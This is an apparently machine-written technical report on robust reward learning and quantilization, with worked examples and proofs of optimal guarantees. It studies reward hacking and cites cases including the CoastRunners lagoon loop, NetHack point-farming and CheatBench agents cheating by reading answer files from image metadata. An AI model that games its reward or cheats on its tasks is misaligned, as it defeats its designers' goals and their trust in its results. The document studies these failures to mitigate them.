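# Robust reward learning with a stated reward and an unknown hidden reward

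## A stated reward, a hidden reward and a set of demonstrations

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number after each attempt and gradually learns to act in ways that increase the total. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, and a person usually has to write it. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a household robot that earns points for moving a mug toward the sink and loses them for breaking it. Such reward functions nearly always leave something out. The robust reward problem describes this situation mathematically. The designer has written down part of what they want, does not know exactly what is missing, and has a record of people doing the task. They want a strategy that is guaranteed to do tolerably well despite the missing part.

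The stock example of an incomplete reward function comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players take the goal to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) recounts how OpenAI researchers used the game score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles there, knocking them over each time they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but its score averaged about 20 percent above that of human players.

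This is an example of specification gaming, or reward hacking, in which an agent does very well by the stated reward but badly by what the designer wanted. The score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the researchers cared about, and the agent found a way to raise it without achieving their goal. Google DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps meant to make the real goal easier to learn, and warns that such rewards can change which behavior is optimal.

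OpenAI might have avoided the problem in that game by rewarding the agent for finishing the race, but designers often can't reward the goal directly. In NetHack, a dungeon-crawling game, a win is easy to detect but so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game score. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters for points. For other goals, such as their example of a suitably polite tone of conversation, nobody knows how to write the rule.

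The problem persists in more capable agents. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine current agents assignments in ten categories, each with an opportunity to cheat. In one category, the agent has to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. Overall cheating scores ranged from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7. Phan and colleagues designed these settings to tempt agents to cheat, so the scores are not rates to expect in ordinary use. Adding a line such as "Don't cheat!" to the instructions could cut cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it, so stating more of what one wants seems to help but not to solve the problem.

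OpenAI's first proposed remedy for the boat was learning from demonstrations, which are examples of people doing the task. The vast majority of players try to complete the course, so an agent that copied them would do the same. But an agent that only copies makes no use of the score, which is flawed but still useful. It ends up about as good as its teachers and picks up their bad habits. In the robust reward problem, the agent has both the demonstrations and the score, and the question is how far it can safely go beyond its teachers in pursuit of a score that nobody fully trusts.

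### The problem stated exactly

Ryan Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gave the problem its name and its general form. (Quantilization is a method of choosing at random among the better-scoring part of what a demonstrator does.) The ingredients are:

- $A$, the set of actions open to the agent. An action can be a single move or a whole way of playing; for tasks with many moves, Carey takes the actions to be complete policies, rules for what to do in every situation.
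- $U$, the explicit reward, which gives every action a number. This is the function the designer writes down.
- $\mathcal{I}$, a family of implicit rewards. Each member $I$ also gives every action a number, and the family contains every version of the missing part that the designer is prepared to regard as possible.
- $D$, the demonstration distribution: the probabilities with which the teacher takes each action.
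- $k$, a number that limits how bad the hidden reward can be, on average, when the teacher is the one acting.

The true reward, which the designer wants maximized, is $V = U + I$ (Carey's paper writes it $U^*$). Writing it as a sum assumes nothing, because the hidden part can be defined as $V - U$ for any true reward. The assumptions that matter are in the choice of $\mathcal{I}$ and $k$. Both are in the same units as $U$, so a $k$ of 0.5 is a small allowance if stated rewards run into the thousands and a large one if they lie between zero and one.

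Carey calls the demonstrations $k$-adequate for a hidden reward $I$ when

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[I(a)] \;\ge\; -k .$$

The left-hand side is the expected hidden reward of the teacher's actions, which is the sum of each action's hidden reward multiplied by the probability that the teacher takes it. The inequality sets a lower bound on this average. The idea is that a person can easily leave something out of a reward function, but will at least demonstrate any required behavior that the function omits. Real teachers may not do this, but the formalism assumes that they do, up to the allowance $k$.

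The agent's job is to choose a strategy $S$, which is a list of probabilities, one for each action. Chance then draws one action from $S$. The best strategy is the one that solves

$$\max_{S}\;\; \min_{\substack{I\in\mathcal{I}\\ \mathbb{E}_{D}[I]\,\ge\,-k}} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim S}\big[\,U(a)+I(a)\,\big].$$

Here, a strategy's guarantee is its lowest expected true reward across all hidden rewards in the family for which the demonstrations are $k$-adequate. The chosen strategy is the one with the highest guarantee.

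We can picture the minimum as an adversary who looks at $S$ and picks the hidden reward under which it does worst. The adversary represents what the designer doesn't know, and the setup doesn't require the designer, the teacher or the world to be hostile. The actual hidden reward is an unknown member of the family, so performance guaranteed under the worst member is also guaranteed under the actual one. However, a strategy built for the worst member may give up a lot of reward under the others. A designer with a fair idea of which omissions were likely could instead weight the hidden rewards by probability and maximize the average. The worst-case version is for designers who can't, or would rather not, assign probabilities to their own oversights.

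The adversary responds to the probabilities in $S$ before the agent draws an action from them, so an agent that randomizes can be harder to hurt than one that always takes the same action.

Without the condition on the demonstrations the whole exercise would be hopeless. Suppose the hidden reward may be any function at all. Whatever $S$ is, it takes some action $a^*$ with positive probability. Set $I(a^*) = -m$ and $I = 0$ everywhere else, and

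$$\mathbb{E}_{S}[U+I] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{S}[U] - m\,S(a^*),$$

which drops below any number one cares to name as $m$ grows. The $k$-adequacy condition blocks this particular move. If the hidden reward is $-m$ on $a^*$ and zero elsewhere, its average over the demonstrations is $-m\,D(a^*)$, so $m$ can be at most $k/D(a^*)$. An action that the teacher takes half the time can conceal a loss of no more than $2k$. If the teacher takes it once in a million times, it can conceal a loss of a million $k$.

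This is why demonstrations help less with the lagoon than one might hope. If hardly any human player drives in circles, $D$ is close to zero there, and a hidden penalty many times larger than the extra points would barely change the teachers' average. The demonstrations tightly limit the hidden reward only where the teachers go. The same gap appears under a different constraint in later work by Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They also train an agent against the worst true reward in a family, but they define the family by its correlation with the stated reward, measured over the situations that a known reference policy visits. They note that the constraint doesn't limit the true reward in situations the reference policy never reaches, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily bad there.

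### Where the formulation comes from

The idea is a few years older than its name. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, developed it in 2015 in terms of an unknown cost. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's workshop paper on quantilizers, illustrates the worry with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash, because its utility function includes only the profits.

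Taylor gave every action a cost $c(a) \ge 0$ that the agent cannot observe, and compared the agent's expected cost with the cost of acting as people ordinarily do. In Carey's notation, the hidden reward is the negative of this cost, $I = -c$, so Taylor's hidden reward can only subtract from the stated reward.

In January 2016 Taylor reached the same result from a different starting point. Taylor assumed that the agent's utility function is an estimate of the true one, off by at most $k$ on average over some base distribution of actions, and that an adversary picks the true function. The adversary gains nothing by making any action better than its estimate, so the worst true functions lie at or below the estimate everywhere. The error is then a cost whose average over the base distribution is at most $k$, which is the same condition as $k$-adequacy, though Taylor did not call it that. Taylor's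 version also let the agent decline to act if it could not guarantee a positive result, while Carey's allows this only if doing nothing is one of the actions.

*Quantilization*, the LessWrong forum's index of posts on the subject, dates Taylor's two posts to 28 September 2015 and 9 January 2016, two by Vanessa Kosoy on tasks with many steps to 12 April 2018, and Carey's to 5 February 2019. Carey wanted to identify the problem that quantilization solves and other methods do not, and wrote the post and then a paper for a workshop on safe machine learning at the ICLR conference in 2019. Between Taylor's cost and the robust reward problem, the base distribution became a record of a human teacher's actions, and the family $\mathcal{I}$ became something to vary, so that the hidden reward could be unexpectedly good as well as unexpectedly bad.

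### Ten actions

One can check most of the theory by hand on a small example with ten actions, numbered 1 to 10. The teacher takes each action 10 percent of the time. The stated reward $U$ of an action is its number, and $k$ is 0.5.

Consider first an agent that imitates, which means that it plays $S = D$ and takes each action a tenth of the time. Its stated reward averages 5.5. Since its probabilities are the teacher's own, the condition on the demonstrations applies to it directly:

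$$\mathbb{E}_{D}[U+I] \;=\; 5.5 + \mathbb{E}_{D}[I] \;\ge\; 5.5 - 0.5 \;=\; 5 .$$

Imitation guarantees an average of at least 5. The calculation does not use any property of the family $\mathcal{I}$, and Carey states the general result that, for any family, imitation guarantees an average of at least $\mathbb{E}_D[U] - k$. On any one occasion, however, the agent may draw action 1 and get a stated reward of 1 and a hidden loss as well.

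Optimization, by contrast, means taking action 10 every time. This earns a stated reward of 10, compared with an average of 5.5 for imitation. Its true reward depends on which actions carry the hidden losses. With ten equally likely demonstrations, $k$-adequacy requires only that the ten hidden rewards add up to at least −5, however that total is divided among the actions.

| Hidden reward | Average over the demonstrations | True reward, imitation | True reward, always action 10 |
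|---|---|---|---|
| 0 on every action | 0 | 5.5 | 10 |
| −0.5 on every action | −0.5 | 5 | 9.5 |
| −5 on action 10, 0 elsewhere | −0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| −105 on action 10, +100 on action 1, 0 elsewhere | −0.5 | 5 | −95 |

A hidden reward of −5 on action 10 is a milder version of the boat's lagoon, since the action with the best score has a defect that the designer left out. The teacher takes action 10 one time in ten, so the defect cannot be worse than −5 unless another action makes up the difference. In the last row, a large hidden benefit on action 1 keeps the teacher's average respectable even though action 10 is disastrous, and the benefit and the harm can grow together without limit. If the family $\mathcal{I}$ allows hidden rewards like that, optimization has no guarantee.

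Whether to allow positive hidden rewards depends on the task. A benefit of 100 on action 1 would mean that the designer's function left out something very good about the action it ranks last. In some tasks that is far-fetched, so Taylor's assumption that the hidden reward is never positive looks reasonable. This assumption rules out the last row. The worst case for optimization is then the loss of 5 on action 10, so it guarantees 5, the same as imitation.

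## When the hidden reward can only lower the total

In the ten-action example, imitation and optimization both guarantee 5 when the hidden reward can never be positive, and so does every random mixture of the two. But an agent that picks at random among actions 8, 9 and 10 guarantees 7.33. Its stated reward is on average one point lower than if it always took action 10, but a defect hidden in any one of the three actions hurts it only a third of the time.

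This agent is a quantilizer. If $I(a) \le 0$ for every action, some quantilizer has the best guarantee of any strategy, and the designer can work out which one from $U$, $D$ and $k$. The algebra is easier with the hidden loss $L(a) = -I(a)$, which is never negative. In these terms, the demonstrations are $k$-adequate when $\mathbb{E}_D[L] \le k$. We assume for now that the set of actions is finite.

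### The quantilizer and its guarantee

A quantilizer copies behavior sampled from the top fraction $q$ of the teacher's demonstrations, ranked by stated reward. The designer picks $q$, which is greater than 0 and at most 1.

To make this exact, list the actions from the highest $U$ to the lowest, with ties in any order. Go down the list adding up the teacher's probabilities until the running total first reaches $q$. The action at which this happens is the threshold action, $t$. Write $D_{\text{above}}$ for the total probability of the actions before it on the list. The $q$-quantilizer, in the form that Carey uses, takes each action with probability

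$$Q_q(a) \;=\; \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ comes before } t,\\[2pt] 1 - D_{\text{above}}/q & \text{if } a = t,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } a \text{ comes after } t. \end{cases}$$

The threshold action gets the probability left over after the better actions. In the ten-action example with $q = 0.25$, actions 10 and 9 each get $0.1/0.25 = 0.4$, and action 8 gets the remaining 0.2. Without a partly included action, the definition would work only when $q$ matched a running total of the action probabilities, added from the best action down.

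With $q = 1$, the quantilizer imitates the teacher. As $q$ shrinks, it drops the teacher's lowest-scoring actions first, until only the teacher's best-scoring action is left. It keeps the teacher's proportions among the actions above the threshold, so if the teacher takes one of them three times as often as another, the quantilizer does too.

Those proportions distinguish a quantilizer from a satisficer, an agent that accepts any action whose score is good enough. MIRI presents quantilization as a way to make satisficing precise, but a satisficer can choose whichever acceptable action it prefers. A satisficer that accepts any score of at least 8 might take action 9 every time. Its guarantee would then be $9 - 5 = 4$, which is worse than copying the teacher.

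The useful property of a quantilizer is that it never takes an action more than $1/q$ times as often as the teacher does:

$$Q_q(a) \;\le\; \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Above the threshold the two sides are equal, and below it the left side is zero. At the threshold action $t$, the running total reaches $q$ once it includes $t$, so $D_{\text{above}} + D(t) \ge q$. Rearranging gives $D(t)/q \ge 1 - D_{\text{above}}/q = Q_q(t)$.

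The guarantee follows in one line. Since no loss is negative, raising the probability on an action can only raise the expected loss, and so

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[L] \;=\; \sum_a Q_q(a)\,L(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,L(a) \;=\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[L]}{q} \;\le\; \frac{k}{q}.$$

The expected true reward of a $q$-quantilizer is therefore at least

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

In MIRI's figures, an agent that samples from the top 10 percent of actions has at most ten times the expected cost of the distribution it samples from, and one that samples from the top 1 percent has at most a hundred times. The agent's hidden loss can therefore be up to $k$ times the teacher's, so the guarantee weakens as $k$ grows. If people doing the task ordinarily cause serious harm that the reward function omits, a 0.01-quantilizer may cause up to a hundred times as much.

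The same bound applies to stranger plans. MIRI imagines a system meant to cure cancer, whose flawed goal would give a high score to lowering cancer rates by spreading another fatal illness. An agent might also hand its task to a more powerful program that maximizes the stated reward. A satisficer could well do this, since maximizing is an effective way to score well enough. A quantilizer chooses either plan at most $1/q$ times as often as the teacher would. This bound helps only if such plans are much rarer than $q$ in $D$.

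### Why no other strategy guarantees more

Carey credits Taylor with both the guarantee and the proof that it is optimal. The proof starts by working out the guarantee of an arbitrary strategy $S$.

Suppose first that $S$ sometimes takes an action that the teacher never takes. A loss on that action doesn't affect the teacher's average, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily large, and $S$ has no guarantee.

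Now suppose that $S$ uses only actions the teacher sometimes takes. The density ratio $S(a)/D(a)$ is how many times more often the agent takes an action than the teacher does. Let $r$ be the highest such ratio, and $a^*$ an action that has it. The adversary's best move is to put the entire loss on $a^*$, setting $L(a^*) = k/D(a^*)$ and $L = 0$ elsewhere. The teacher's average loss is then exactly $k$, and the agent's is $S(a^*)\,k/D(a^*) = rk$. Spreading the loss over other actions can't do more damage, because

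$$\mathbb{E}_S[L] \;=\; \sum_a \frac{S(a)}{D(a)}\,D(a)\,L(a) \;\le\; r\,\mathbb{E}_D[L] \;\le\; rk .$$

The guarantee of $S$ is therefore exactly

$$\mathbb{E}_S[U] - rk .$$

Here, a strategy's worst-case total depends only on its average stated reward and its highest density ratio. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to optimize or imitate takes action 10 with probability 0.55, which is 5.5 times the teacher's rate. Its stated reward averages 7.75, but the adversary can subtract $5.5 \times 0.5 = 2.75$, leaving 5. The coin toss fails because it gives action 10 a high ratio while still wasting probability on actions 1 to 5.

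The next step is to find the strategy with the most stated reward for a given highest ratio $r$. If $q = 1/r$, each action's probability $S(a)$ can be at most $D(a)/q$. The obvious way to get a high average is to fill the best action up to its limit, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out, as a $q$-quantilizer does.

To check that this is optimal, let $M = U(t)$ be the stated reward of the threshold action. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting $M$ from every reward leaves the difference between the two averages unchanged:

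$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] - \mathbb{E}_S[U] \;=\; \sum_a \big(Q_q(a) - S(a)\big)\big(U(a) - M\big).$$

For an action above the threshold, neither factor is negative, since the quantilizer gives it the highest probability allowed. For an action below the threshold, neither factor is positive, since the quantilizer never takes it. At the threshold, the second factor is zero. No term in the sum is negative, so the quantilizer gets at least as much stated reward as $S$, and its expected loss has the same upper bound, $k/q = rk$. So for every strategy with a guarantee, there is a quantilizer that does at least as well.

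### Choosing q

The theorem leaves the choice of $q$ open. In Taylor's original formulation, the designer sets $q$ for safety by deciding what multiple of the teacher's expected cost is tolerable, and the quantilizer earns as much stated reward as possible within that limit. In the robust reward problem, the designer has already put a number on the teacher's hidden loss, and that number determines the best $q$. The derivation below is this report's own.

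Imagine that the adversary has to commit to a hidden reward first, and that the agent sees it before acting. The agent will take the action with the highest true reward, so the adversary wants to make that maximum as low as possible. Putting the whole loss on one action is now a poor plan, because the agent will simply take the next best. The adversary does better to bring every high-scoring action down to one level $v$ and leave the others alone:

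$$I(a) \;=\; -\,(U(a) - v)^+ .$$

Here $x^+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The lower the level, the larger the teacher's average loss, which may not exceed $k$. The lowest level the adversary can afford is the $v$ that solves

$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[(U - v)^+\big] \;=\; k .$$

For $k > 0$ the equation has exactly one solution, because the left side falls steadily to zero as $v$ rises to the highest score in the demonstrations. Under this hidden reward no action is worth more than $v$, so no strategy can average more than $v$. The agent must allow for this hidden reward, so no strategy can guarantee more than $v$.

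A quantilizer reaches that limit. Let $q$ be the share of the demonstrations whose stated reward is above $v$. The $q$-quantilizer then takes only those actions, in the teacher's proportions, and its average stated reward is $v$ plus their average excess over $v$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] \;=\; v + \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[(U-v)^+]}{q} \;=\; v + \frac{k}{q}.$$

Subtracting the worst possible loss, $k/q$, leaves exactly $v$. So $v$ is the best guarantee available, and the best $q$ is the share of demonstrations that score above $v$.

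In the ten-action example, the equation requires the excesses over $v$ to add up to 5. If $v$ lies between 7 and 8, only actions 8, 9 and 10 exceed it, and $27 - 3v = 5$ gives $v = 22/3$, or about 7.33. The adversary lowers action 10 by 2.67, action 9 by 1.67 and action 8 by 0.67. The table gives the guarantees of several quantilizers for comparison.

| $q$ | Actions in use | Average stated reward | Worst expected loss, $k/q$ | Guarantee |
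|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 9–10 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 8–10 | 9 | 1.67 | 7.33 |
| 0.4 | 7–10 | 8.5 | 1.25 | 7.25 |
| 0.5 | 6–10 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 1–10 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

The guarantee is fairly flat around its peak, so a designer who sets $q$ to 0.4 instead of 0.3 loses very little. It falls much faster as $q$ gets small, because the loss term then grows quickly.

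One can also find the best cutoff without solving an equation. When the quantilizer adds another action from the list, its new guarantee is a weighted average of the old guarantee and that action's stated reward, so adding the action helps exactly when its stated reward is above the current guarantee. Action 10 alone gives a guarantee of 5. Action 9 has a stated reward above 5, so adding it raises the guarantee to 7. Action 8 has a stated reward above 7, so adding it raises the guarantee to 7.33. Action 7 has a stated reward below 7.33, so the best cutoff is after action 8.

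In these proofs, the adversary that sees the strategy first puts all the loss on a single action, while the one that moves first spreads the loss to level the true rewards of the top actions. Both do equally well against the best quantilizer. Actions 8, 9 and 10 have the same density ratio, so a loss of 5 on any one of them lowers the agent's average reward by 1.67, and the levelled loss lowers it by the same amount. The levelling also shows why an agent would be content to randomize. *infrafunctions and robust optimization*, an essay on worst-case reasoning over sets of utility functions, proves that mixing actions is optimal for an ordinary utility function only if each action in the mixture is itself optimal. After levelling, the three top actions all have a true reward of 7.33, so they meet this condition.

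The essay also gives a more general theorem that includes quantilization as one case. That case has the same setup as Taylor's January 2016 version, where the stated reward is an estimate with a limited average error. The best response keeps the part of the distribution that scores above a threshold and discards the rest. The theorem leaves the threshold as an unspecified constant, and the equation for $v$ determines its value.

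The equation for $v$ also appears in a search problem. Ferguson's *House-Hunting Without Second Moments* considers someone who pays a fixed cost for each offer they look at, must look at least once, and receives the value of the last offer when they stop. Suppose the offers are actions drawn from $D$, the value of an offer is its stated reward, and each look costs $k$. Let $v$ be the searcher's expected gain from continuing. They should accept any offer above $v$, so $v$ must equal the expected value of the larger of the next offer and $v$, minus $k$. Rearranging gives the same equation, $\mathbb{E}_D[(U-v)^+] = k$.

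A searcher who accepts a share $q$ of offers looks at $1/q$ of them on average and so pays $k/q$. The offer they accept has the same distribution as a quantilizer's action. One can run a quantilizer the same way, by sampling imitations of the teacher until one scores above $v$. Each additional sample makes the agent more selective and exposes it, on average, to another $k$ of hidden loss. The rule that the searcher must look at least once corresponds to the limit $q \le 1$, and taking the first offer regardless of its value corresponds to imitation.

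### When imitation or optimization is enough

How much a quantilizer gains over imitation depends on how many poor actions it can leave out. Imitation guarantees $\mathbb{E}_D[U] - k$. A little algebra with the equation for $v$ gives the difference:

$$v - \big(\mathbb{E}_D[U] - k\big) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_D\big[(v - U)^+\big].$$

The gain equals the average amount by which the demonstrations fall short of $v$. In the example, actions 1 to 7 fall short by a total of 23.3. Averaged over all ten actions, this is 2.33, which equals the difference between 7.33 and 5.

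If $U$ is flat, every action has the same score, so departing from the teacher adds risk without adding reward, and imitation is best. More generally, imitation is best when $k$ is at least the gap between the teacher's average stated reward and the lowest stated reward the teacher ever gets. That gap is 4.5 in the ten-action example, so $k$ would have to be nine times as large for imitation to be best.

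This condition is stricter than it may seem, because a single rare blunder can violate it. Suppose the teacher scores 10 in 99 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, with $k = 0.5$. The best strategy avoids the blunder and guarantees 9.49, compared with 9.4 for exact imitation. Imitation is slightly suboptimal here, but a designer might reasonably decide that a gain of 0.09 doesn't justify building a quantilizer.

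At the other extreme, when $k = 0$, the hidden reward's average over the demonstrations can't be negative. Since the hidden reward is never positive, it must be zero on every action the teacher takes. The agent can safely choose whichever of those actions has the highest stated reward. Actions the teacher never takes are as dangerous as before.

With a finite list of actions, optimizing within the teacher's repertoire can also be best for small positive $k$. In the example, always taking action 10 guarantees $10 - 10k$, and including action 9 helps only when that guarantee drops below 9, meaning $k$ exceeds 0.1.

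| $k$ | Best $q$ | Best guarantee | Imitation | Always action 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 5.45 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 7.33 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 4.17 | 3.5 | −10 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −40 |

A designer who gets $k$ wrong will pick the wrong $q$, and in this example guessing too low reduces the guarantee more than guessing too high. Suppose the designer assumes 0.5 when the teacher's hidden loss is as high as 2. The agent uses $q = 0.3$, and its real guarantee is $9 - 2/0.3 = 2.33$, well below the 4.17 it could have had and also below the 3.5 from plain imitation. If the designer assumes 2 when the truth is 0.5, the agent uses $q = 0.6$ and guarantees 6.67, not far below the best possible 7.33.

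### Why a fixed action fails when actions are continuous

Always taking action 10 had a guarantee only because the teacher takes that action a tenth of the time. If the task instead has $n$ equally likely actions, with stated rewards spread evenly up to 10, the adversary can hide a loss of $nk$ in the top action. With $k = 0.5$ and a thousand actions, always taking the top action guarantees only $10 - 500 = -490$.

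In many tasks the actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel or the force of a grip. If the teacher's choices have a smooth distribution, the teacher has zero probability of choosing any exact angle. The adversary can then put a loss of any size on the exact angle the agent chooses without changing the teacher's average. So no fixed action has a guarantee, however good its score and however close it is to what the teacher usually does.

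A quantilizer avoids this problem because it spreads its choices over a range that the teacher visits with probability $q$. If the teacher's stated rewards are spread evenly and continuously from 0 to 10, with $k = 0.5$ as before, the equation for $v$ becomes $(10 - v)^2/20 = 0.5$. This gives $v = 10 - \sqrt{10}$, or about 6.84, and the best $q$ is about 0.32. For other values of $k$ up to 5, the best $q$ in this example is $\sqrt{k/5}$. To halve $q$, a designer must therefore be confident that the teacher's hidden loss is a quarter as large.

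The failure also affects some methods that look like reasonable compromises. One could choose the single action that maximizes

$$U(a) + \lambda \log D(a),$$

where $D(a)$ is now the density of the teacher's choices at $a$ and $\lambda > 0$ sets how much the agent cares about staying close to the teacher. The logarithm is very negative where the teacher rarely goes, so the second term penalizes unusual actions. (With a minus sign in front of it, the formula would reward them.) But the agent still ends up at one point, and one point has probability zero even in the busiest part of the teacher's range. Raising $\lambda$ moves the agent to a more ordinary action without giving it any guarantee.

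Carey makes this point about every algorithm that picks one action to maximize a weighted sum of an optimization objective and an imitation objective. As far as Carey knew in 2019, all published methods for combining reinforcement learning with imitation were variations on such a sum. Their designers weren't trying to handle errors in the reward function, and a method can work well for its intended purpose without such a worst-case guarantee. A penalty on the whole distribution $S$ also differs from a penalty on the chosen action because it can lead the agent to randomize.

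Sampling from even a narrow range of choices restores some guarantee, though it may not be a useful one. In the continuous example, an agent that samples from the top 1 percent of demonstrations gets an average stated reward of 9.95, but its worst expected loss is 50.

Research on bandit problems has run into a similar obstacle. In these problems, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's result. The learner is usually judged by how close it comes to the best action, but when there are infinitely many actions, the best one may be an isolated point that the learner has no realistic chance of finding. *Infinite Action Contextual Bandits with Reusable Data Exhaust* (2023) calls that standard "minimax prohibitive in infinite action spaces" and instead compares the learner with the best strategy whose density ratio to a fixed base distribution stays below a chosen limit.

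*Contextual Bandits with Smooth Regret* (2022) uses the same benchmark and writes the limit as $1/h$. If $q = h$, a $q$-quantilizer earns the most of any strategy within this limit. The bandit problem uses the limit because the learner can't find an isolated good point, whereas the robust reward problem uses it because the agent can't rule out an isolated bad one.

The bandit work also connects this benchmark to the ordinary one when payoffs are Lipschitz, meaning that they change by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance between actions. A comparable assumption about the hidden loss would limit how much an agent could lose by always taking the same action. Suppose the actions are the points of a line from 0 to 1, the teacher chooses evenly among them, and the hidden loss changes by at most $\Lambda$ per unit of distance. If the loss at an endpoint is $m$, nearby actions must also have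 losses. For $m \le \Lambda$, this adds at least $m^2/(2\Lambda)$ to the teacher's average loss. Since that average can't exceed $k$, the loss at the endpoint is at most $\sqrt{2\Lambda k}$. With $k = 0.5$ and $\Lambda = 9$, it is at most 3, so an agent that always took an endpoint with a stated reward of 10 would be sure of at least 7.

A designer would need some reason to believe that hidden losses vary so gradually. Many change abruptly, as when a small change in grip makes a robot crush a mug instead of carrying it.

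## How the best strategy changes with the limits on the hidden reward

The argument for quantilizing assumed that the hidden reward is never positive, but a stated reward can also leave out something good. Suppose the designer of a household robot scores each run by how quickly a mug reaches the sink. Some of the people who demonstrate the task wipe the counter on the way, which takes time and earns no points, so their runs rank near the bottom. A quantilizer would drop those runs and leave the counter dirty, so it would do worse than the people it learned from.

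Carey extended Taylor's result by changing the limits on the hidden reward. The hidden reward may have a ceiling $b$, a floor $-c$, or neither. Depending on which limits hold, the best strategy can be quantilization, imitation or optimization.

### A ceiling above zero

Suppose that $I(a) \le b$ for every action, with $b \ge 0$ and no floor. Let $L(a) = b - I(a)$ be the amount by which an action falls short of the best it could have been. This shortfall is never negative, its average over the demonstrations is at most $k + b$, and the true reward is $U + b - L$. So the problem is the one already solved, with $b$ added to every stated reward and $k + b$ in place of $k$. A $q$-quantilizer therefore guarantees

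$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] + b - \frac{k+b}{q} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,b .$$

This is Theorem 5 in Carey's paper. Adding a constant to all the stated rewards doesn't change their ranking, so some quantilizer still has the best guarantee of any strategy.

The last term is new. The factor $(1-q)/q$ is the amount of demonstrated behavior that the agent leaves out for each unit it keeps. With ten equally likely actions and $q = 0.3$, the agent leaves out seven actions and keeps three. The adversary can put a benefit of $b$ on each of the seven, and each unit of benefit allows one more unit of loss on the three the agent keeps, actions 8, 9 and 10. With $k = 0.5$, the total loss on those three can reach $5 + 7b$ without lowering the teacher's average below −0.5.

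The best cutoff also follows from the earlier solution. The level $v$ now solves

$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[(U-v)^+\big] \;=\; k + b,$$

the best $q$ is the share of demonstrations that score above $v$, and the best guarantee is $v + b$. For $b = 2$ in the ten-action example, the excesses over $v$ must add up to 25. Actions 4 to 10 exceed it, so $49 - 7v = 25$, which gives $v = 3.43$ and a guarantee of 5.43.

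| Ceiling $b$ | Best $q$ | Best guarantee | Guarantee if the agent keeps $q = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 6.17 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 5.43 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | −2 |

An agent that keeps $q = 0.3$ loses all its advantage over imitation once hidden benefits can be as large as 1, which is only the gap between one action's stated reward and the next. The earlier condition for imitation to be best still applies with $k + b$ in place of $k$, so in this example imitation is best for any ceiling of 4 or more.

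A positive ceiling also lowers the reward the agent can guarantee when it has a good teacher. With $k = 0$, the teacher's average hidden reward is at least zero. If there are no hidden benefits, the agent can safely take action 10 every time and get 10. If $b = 2$, some actions may be good enough to offset the harm from other actions in that average, so the best strategy is to quantilize with $q = 0.6$, which guarantees only 6.17.

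### No limit in either direction

With neither a ceiling nor a floor, imitation is the only strategy that has any guarantee. It guarantees $\mathbb{E}_D[U] - k$, as it does for every family of hidden rewards (Theorem 9). Carey's proof that nothing else works (Theorem 10) is short. If $S$ differs from $D$, the agent takes some action $a_+$ more often than the teacher does and some action $a_-$ less often. Suppose first that the teacher sometimes takes $a_+$. The adversary sets

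$$I(a_+) = -\frac{m}{D(a_+)}, \qquad I(a_-) = +\frac{m}{D(a_-)},$$

and zero elsewhere. The loss and the gain cancel in the teacher's average, which is zero for any $m$. The agent's expected hidden reward is

$$m\left(\frac{S(a_-)}{D(a_-)} - \frac{S(a_+)}{D(a_+)}\right).$$

The first ratio is below 1 and the second is above 1, so the total falls without limit as $m$ grows. If the teacher never takes $a_+$, the adversary can assign that action an unlimited loss.

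Even a tiny departure from the teacher can lose more hidden reward than the stated reward can make up. Suppose an agent matches the teacher except that it takes action 10 with probability 0.11 and action 1 with probability 0.09. If the hidden reward is -1,000 for action 10 and +1,000 for action 1, the agent loses 20 points on average, which is more than any stated reward in the example.

This affects imitation too. As Carey notes, a program trained to imitate sees only samples of the teacher's behavior, so it will not reproduce $D$ exactly. Its actual strategy therefore has no guarantee. Even loose limits on the hidden reward provide one. If copying errors move a total probability $\delta$ from some actions to others, and the hidden reward lies between $-c$ and $b$, the agent's expected hidden reward is at most $\delta(b + c)$ below the teacher's. A designer who intends only to imitate would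 therefore still want to know roughly how large $b$ and $c$ are.

### A floor and no ceiling

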